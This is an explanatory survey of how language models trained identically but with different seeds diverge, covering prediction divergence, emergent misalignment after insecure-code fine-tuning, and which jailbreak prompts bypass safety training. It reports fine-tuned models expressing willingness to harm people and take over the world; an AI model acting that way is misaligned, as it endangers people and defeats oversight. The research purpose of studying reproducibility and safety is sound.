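Few research groups can afford to pretrain a large language model more than once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models pretrained several times, or from larger ones pretrained once and fine-tuned several times.

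### How far next-word predictions diverge

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much these probabilities differ between runs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For runs A and B reading the same text, it is

$$\text{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_w p_A(w)\ln\frac{p_A(w)}{p_B(w)},$$

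where the sum covers all possible next words $w$. Suppose only two words are possible, and run A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while run B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.365-0.139=0.226.$$

It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Both runs favour the first word, so comparing their top choices would not show this difference. Swapping A and B gives 0.311, and the average over pairs of runs includes both directions.

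One study compared the predictions of five training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It used 4,662 points in held-out text from the Pile, the collection on which the models had trained, so the main experiment is not a strict OOD test.

The divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
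| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all words |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Common words more often, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Words that fit the context, but differently in each run |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | More settled predictions |

The models' average loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar. This can happen when runs improve on different contexts. For example, two runs might start by giving the right word a probability of 0.5 in each of two contexts. If run A then raises that probability to 0.9 in the first context only, and run B does so in the second only, both runs' average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44.

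Larger models converged again faster in the fourth and last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues note that this phase began around the time the models developed induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the timing alone does not establish this. The first phases overlapped with a gradual increase in the learning rate, which may have affected their shape.

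Agreement between runs varied greatly with word frequency, which the average does not show. Runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. This is probably because each rare word appears in few training examples, which leaves its probability less constrained. If so, the runs differ most on words with the fewest training examples, even in text from a familiar source.

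### The same skill in different layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how nine runs of the smallest Pythia model use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the word in each pair of sentences, and checked how well these distances matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

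The match improved sharply at similar points in all nine runs, although the final scores varied. Attention from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it also changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. But the head with the strongest such attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others, so a researcher who found it in one run would often miss it by looking in the same layer of another.

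The runs may use the same method despite the different locations, since a head in layer 4 could perform the same function as one in layer 3. In the main released model, disabling two heads in layer 3 made the representations match human ratings less well. Rivière and Trott did not repeat that experiment on the other runs, so it is unknown how much those runs depend on their own strongest heads.

### Emergent misalignment in two runs per model

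Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after such training, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced answers expressing a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably this happens in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. The abstract gives the models' sizes as 8 billion to 671 billion weights, but the results also include a 4-billion-weight model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters.

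Every run on insecure code had a control trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The study covered more than a million responses across all its tests.

The table shows how many points lower the model trained on insecure code scored than its control.

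| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | One |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | One |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | One |

Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and six showed no significant misalignment with either. One model had results for only one seed, and it showed no significant misalignment either.

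The three models with one significant result are weaker evidence of seed variation than they appear. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the *p*-values of 0.205 and 0.010 imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. The two results differ by 0.95 points, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 1.4, so the two runs may have been equally misaligned. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. If the true rate were 70%, both runs would be misaligned only 49% of the time.

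Larger models tended to show more misalignment (correlation 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion weights). Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this correlation could be due to the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o. Size alone also doesn't determine the outcome, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as the consistently misaligned version.

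### Stopping before misalignment appears

In the seven misaligned runs, the latest checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than its control had already learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task. The figure was at least 90% in five of the runs. Stopping training early could therefore preserve most of the intended skill.

The right time to stop training varied between seeds. One run of Qwen3-235B passed the test at step 24 of 40, with 97% of the task learned. The other last passed at step 12, with 75% learned, and was significantly misaligned by step 24. A stopping point chosen from one run can therefore be too late for another. A slightly misaligned version can also pass the test, because a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no misalignment.

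Training on reckless medical advice had a much more consistent effect. All 12 models became misaligned by a yes-or-no measure, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task skill. The test included questions about harm and safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code, so the inputs were less unfamiliar to these models than to those in the coding experiment.

An average alignment score can hide differences in behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed widely in which kinds they showed. Two seeds with the same average score could differ in the same way, and only a comparison by category or by question would show it.

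*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. A test of seed variation therefore has to use exactly the same examples for every seed.

### Searching for a better-aligned solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. For most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. A run with low loss and good alignment might have found a different minimum.

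In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest alignment gap among these pairs. If a run with a loss of 1.1 scored 80 and a run with a loss of 1.2 scored 75, the gap would be 5 points.

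This measure is the largest of many differences between noisy scores, so it will usually be above zero by chance. The gap shrank as the researchers evaluated more answers, as expected if it were mostly noise, and they found no meaningful alternative minimum. They note that the runs might all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment.

This search used one model and one dataset, and nothing in the training discouraged the usual solution. In Qian and Pehlevan's experiments with recurrent networks, 40 ordinary runs all found the same kind of solution, but adding a penalty for resembling it led to others. A similar penalty during fine-tuning would therefore be a stronger test of whether a well-aligned solution exists.

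### Training variation and sampling error

Published test scores often come with a margin of error that reflects only the limited number of test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that variation between training runs can exceed this margin. They used LoRA with three seeds to fine-tune a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The seed changed the adapters' initial weights and the order of the examples.

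The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The researchers estimate the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. That ratio is very uncertain with only three runs, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Much of the low score came from logic questions, on which that run scored 35.6 while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. It also failed to give its final answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Other behaviour differed little between the runs. All three reasoned in Greek, typically for 132, 148 and 152 words.

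Asking one model more questions, or sampling more answers from it, gives a better estimate of that model's score but no information about what another training run would produce. On a fixed set of questions, suppose the researchers train $K$ runs and collect $R$ full sets of answers from each. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{KR}.$$

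More answers reduce only the second term. Take a training standard deviation of 4.4 points and an answer-sampling standard deviation of 2 points:

| Runs | Sets of answers per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Three runs with one set of answers each are more informative than a hundred sets from a single run, but three are still too few to detect small effects. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from their estimate of the spread that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training methods would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Most of the effects they had measured earlier from single runs were no larger than the variation between seeds.

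### Refusals across 75 pretraining runs

Safety scores also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports different harmfulness scores for models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning.

The researchers started with 75 models of 1 billion weights, trained on 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training, and recorded how often the model did not refuse.

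For every pair of models, they correlated these rates across prompts. Noise from having only 20 responses lowers such a correlation, so they divided the raw value $r$ by a correction based on each model's reliability, $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

If both reliabilities are 0.9, for example, a raw correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.80. The corrected averages were:

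| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changed which prompts got past a model's safety training much more than a new order of safety examples did. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. Even unrelated models are highly correlated in which prompts get past them, partly because every model finds some requests easy to refuse and some disguises work on nearly all models. On the prompts where the researchers could remove these common effects, the gap in correlation between pairs that differed only in the order of safety examples and pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data widened from 0.21 to 0.53.

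They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Small numerical differences between computations thus changed the model almost as much as changing the seed did. A tiny change to one weight had a similar effect in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

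How often a model failed to refuse and which prompts it failed on depended on different factors. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of safety examples for 19%. Two models can have almost perfectly correlated responses but different overall failure rates, because correlation does not measure differences in average level.

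A single model gave a poor estimate of the typical rate for its pretraining data, with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points (3.44/√3). Ranking two data collections using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against each collection's six-model average.

These refusal results come from an automatic classifier that missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but an audit lowered this to 28%. The comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates, since human labels for four models also showed that models from the same pretraining run were more similar than models from different runs.

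### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Several methods reduce the cost of studying seeds, but each leaves out some variation:

| Method | Variation it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Change only the data order or only the initial weights | The other source of randomness |
| Retrain adapters on one pretrained model | Differences between pretraining runs |
| Compare saved versions from the end of one run | Lasting differences between runs |
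| Pretrain small models several times | Behaviour that appears only in large models |

Changing only the initial weights or only the data order produces most of the variation that changing both would, provided the change is made from the start of training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by averaging the predictions of separately trained language models, which reduces the loss only if those predictions differ. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than the researchers estimate any single model could reach on the same data, however large. Changing just one of the two sources of randomness gave most of this benefit. In the refusal experiments of Chang and colleagues, pairs of pretraining runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike than pairs that shared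 neither.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in test scores among 1.3-billion-parameter models when only the initial weights varied. Varying only the initial weights is mainly useful for identifying where variation comes from. It saves computing time only if fewer runs are needed, since every run still requires full pretraining.

Researchers sometimes accidentally vary only one source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed changed the initial weights but not the order of the training examples, so the paper treats its measured spread as a lower limit.

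Initial weights and data order can differ in how much they affect a model's behaviour. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on number sequences written by another model that favoured a particular animal. When a fine-tuned model and the model that wrote its data shared initial weights but not data order, 47% of the fine-tuned models ended with a stronger preference for that animal than any control model had, compared with 16% when they shared only data order.

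Retraining adapters takes far less compute than pretraining from several seeds, and is the right test for a company that will fine-tune one particular pretrained model. But all the runs share whatever that model learned. The correlations of 0.984 and 0.811 in the refusal study show how much variation this can hide, and changing the pretraining seed also reduced agreement between fine-tuned BERT models. Resetting a model's top layers, as in the Qwen2.5 experiments, adds some variation, but the runs still share the lower layers.

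*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much test scores vary among the last few saved versions of a single run, which takes even less compute and requires no retraining. This shows whether a score depends on exactly when training stopped. It would detect the late swings in the grammar transformers, but not a run that had stably learned the wrong rule.

Small models take less compute to retrain in full, but their variation across seeds may not match that of larger models. In Pythia, larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, so studies of small models could overestimate the variation. Such studies could also miss variation in emergent misalignment altogether, since no model below 30 billion weights in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiment showed a significant effect with any seed.
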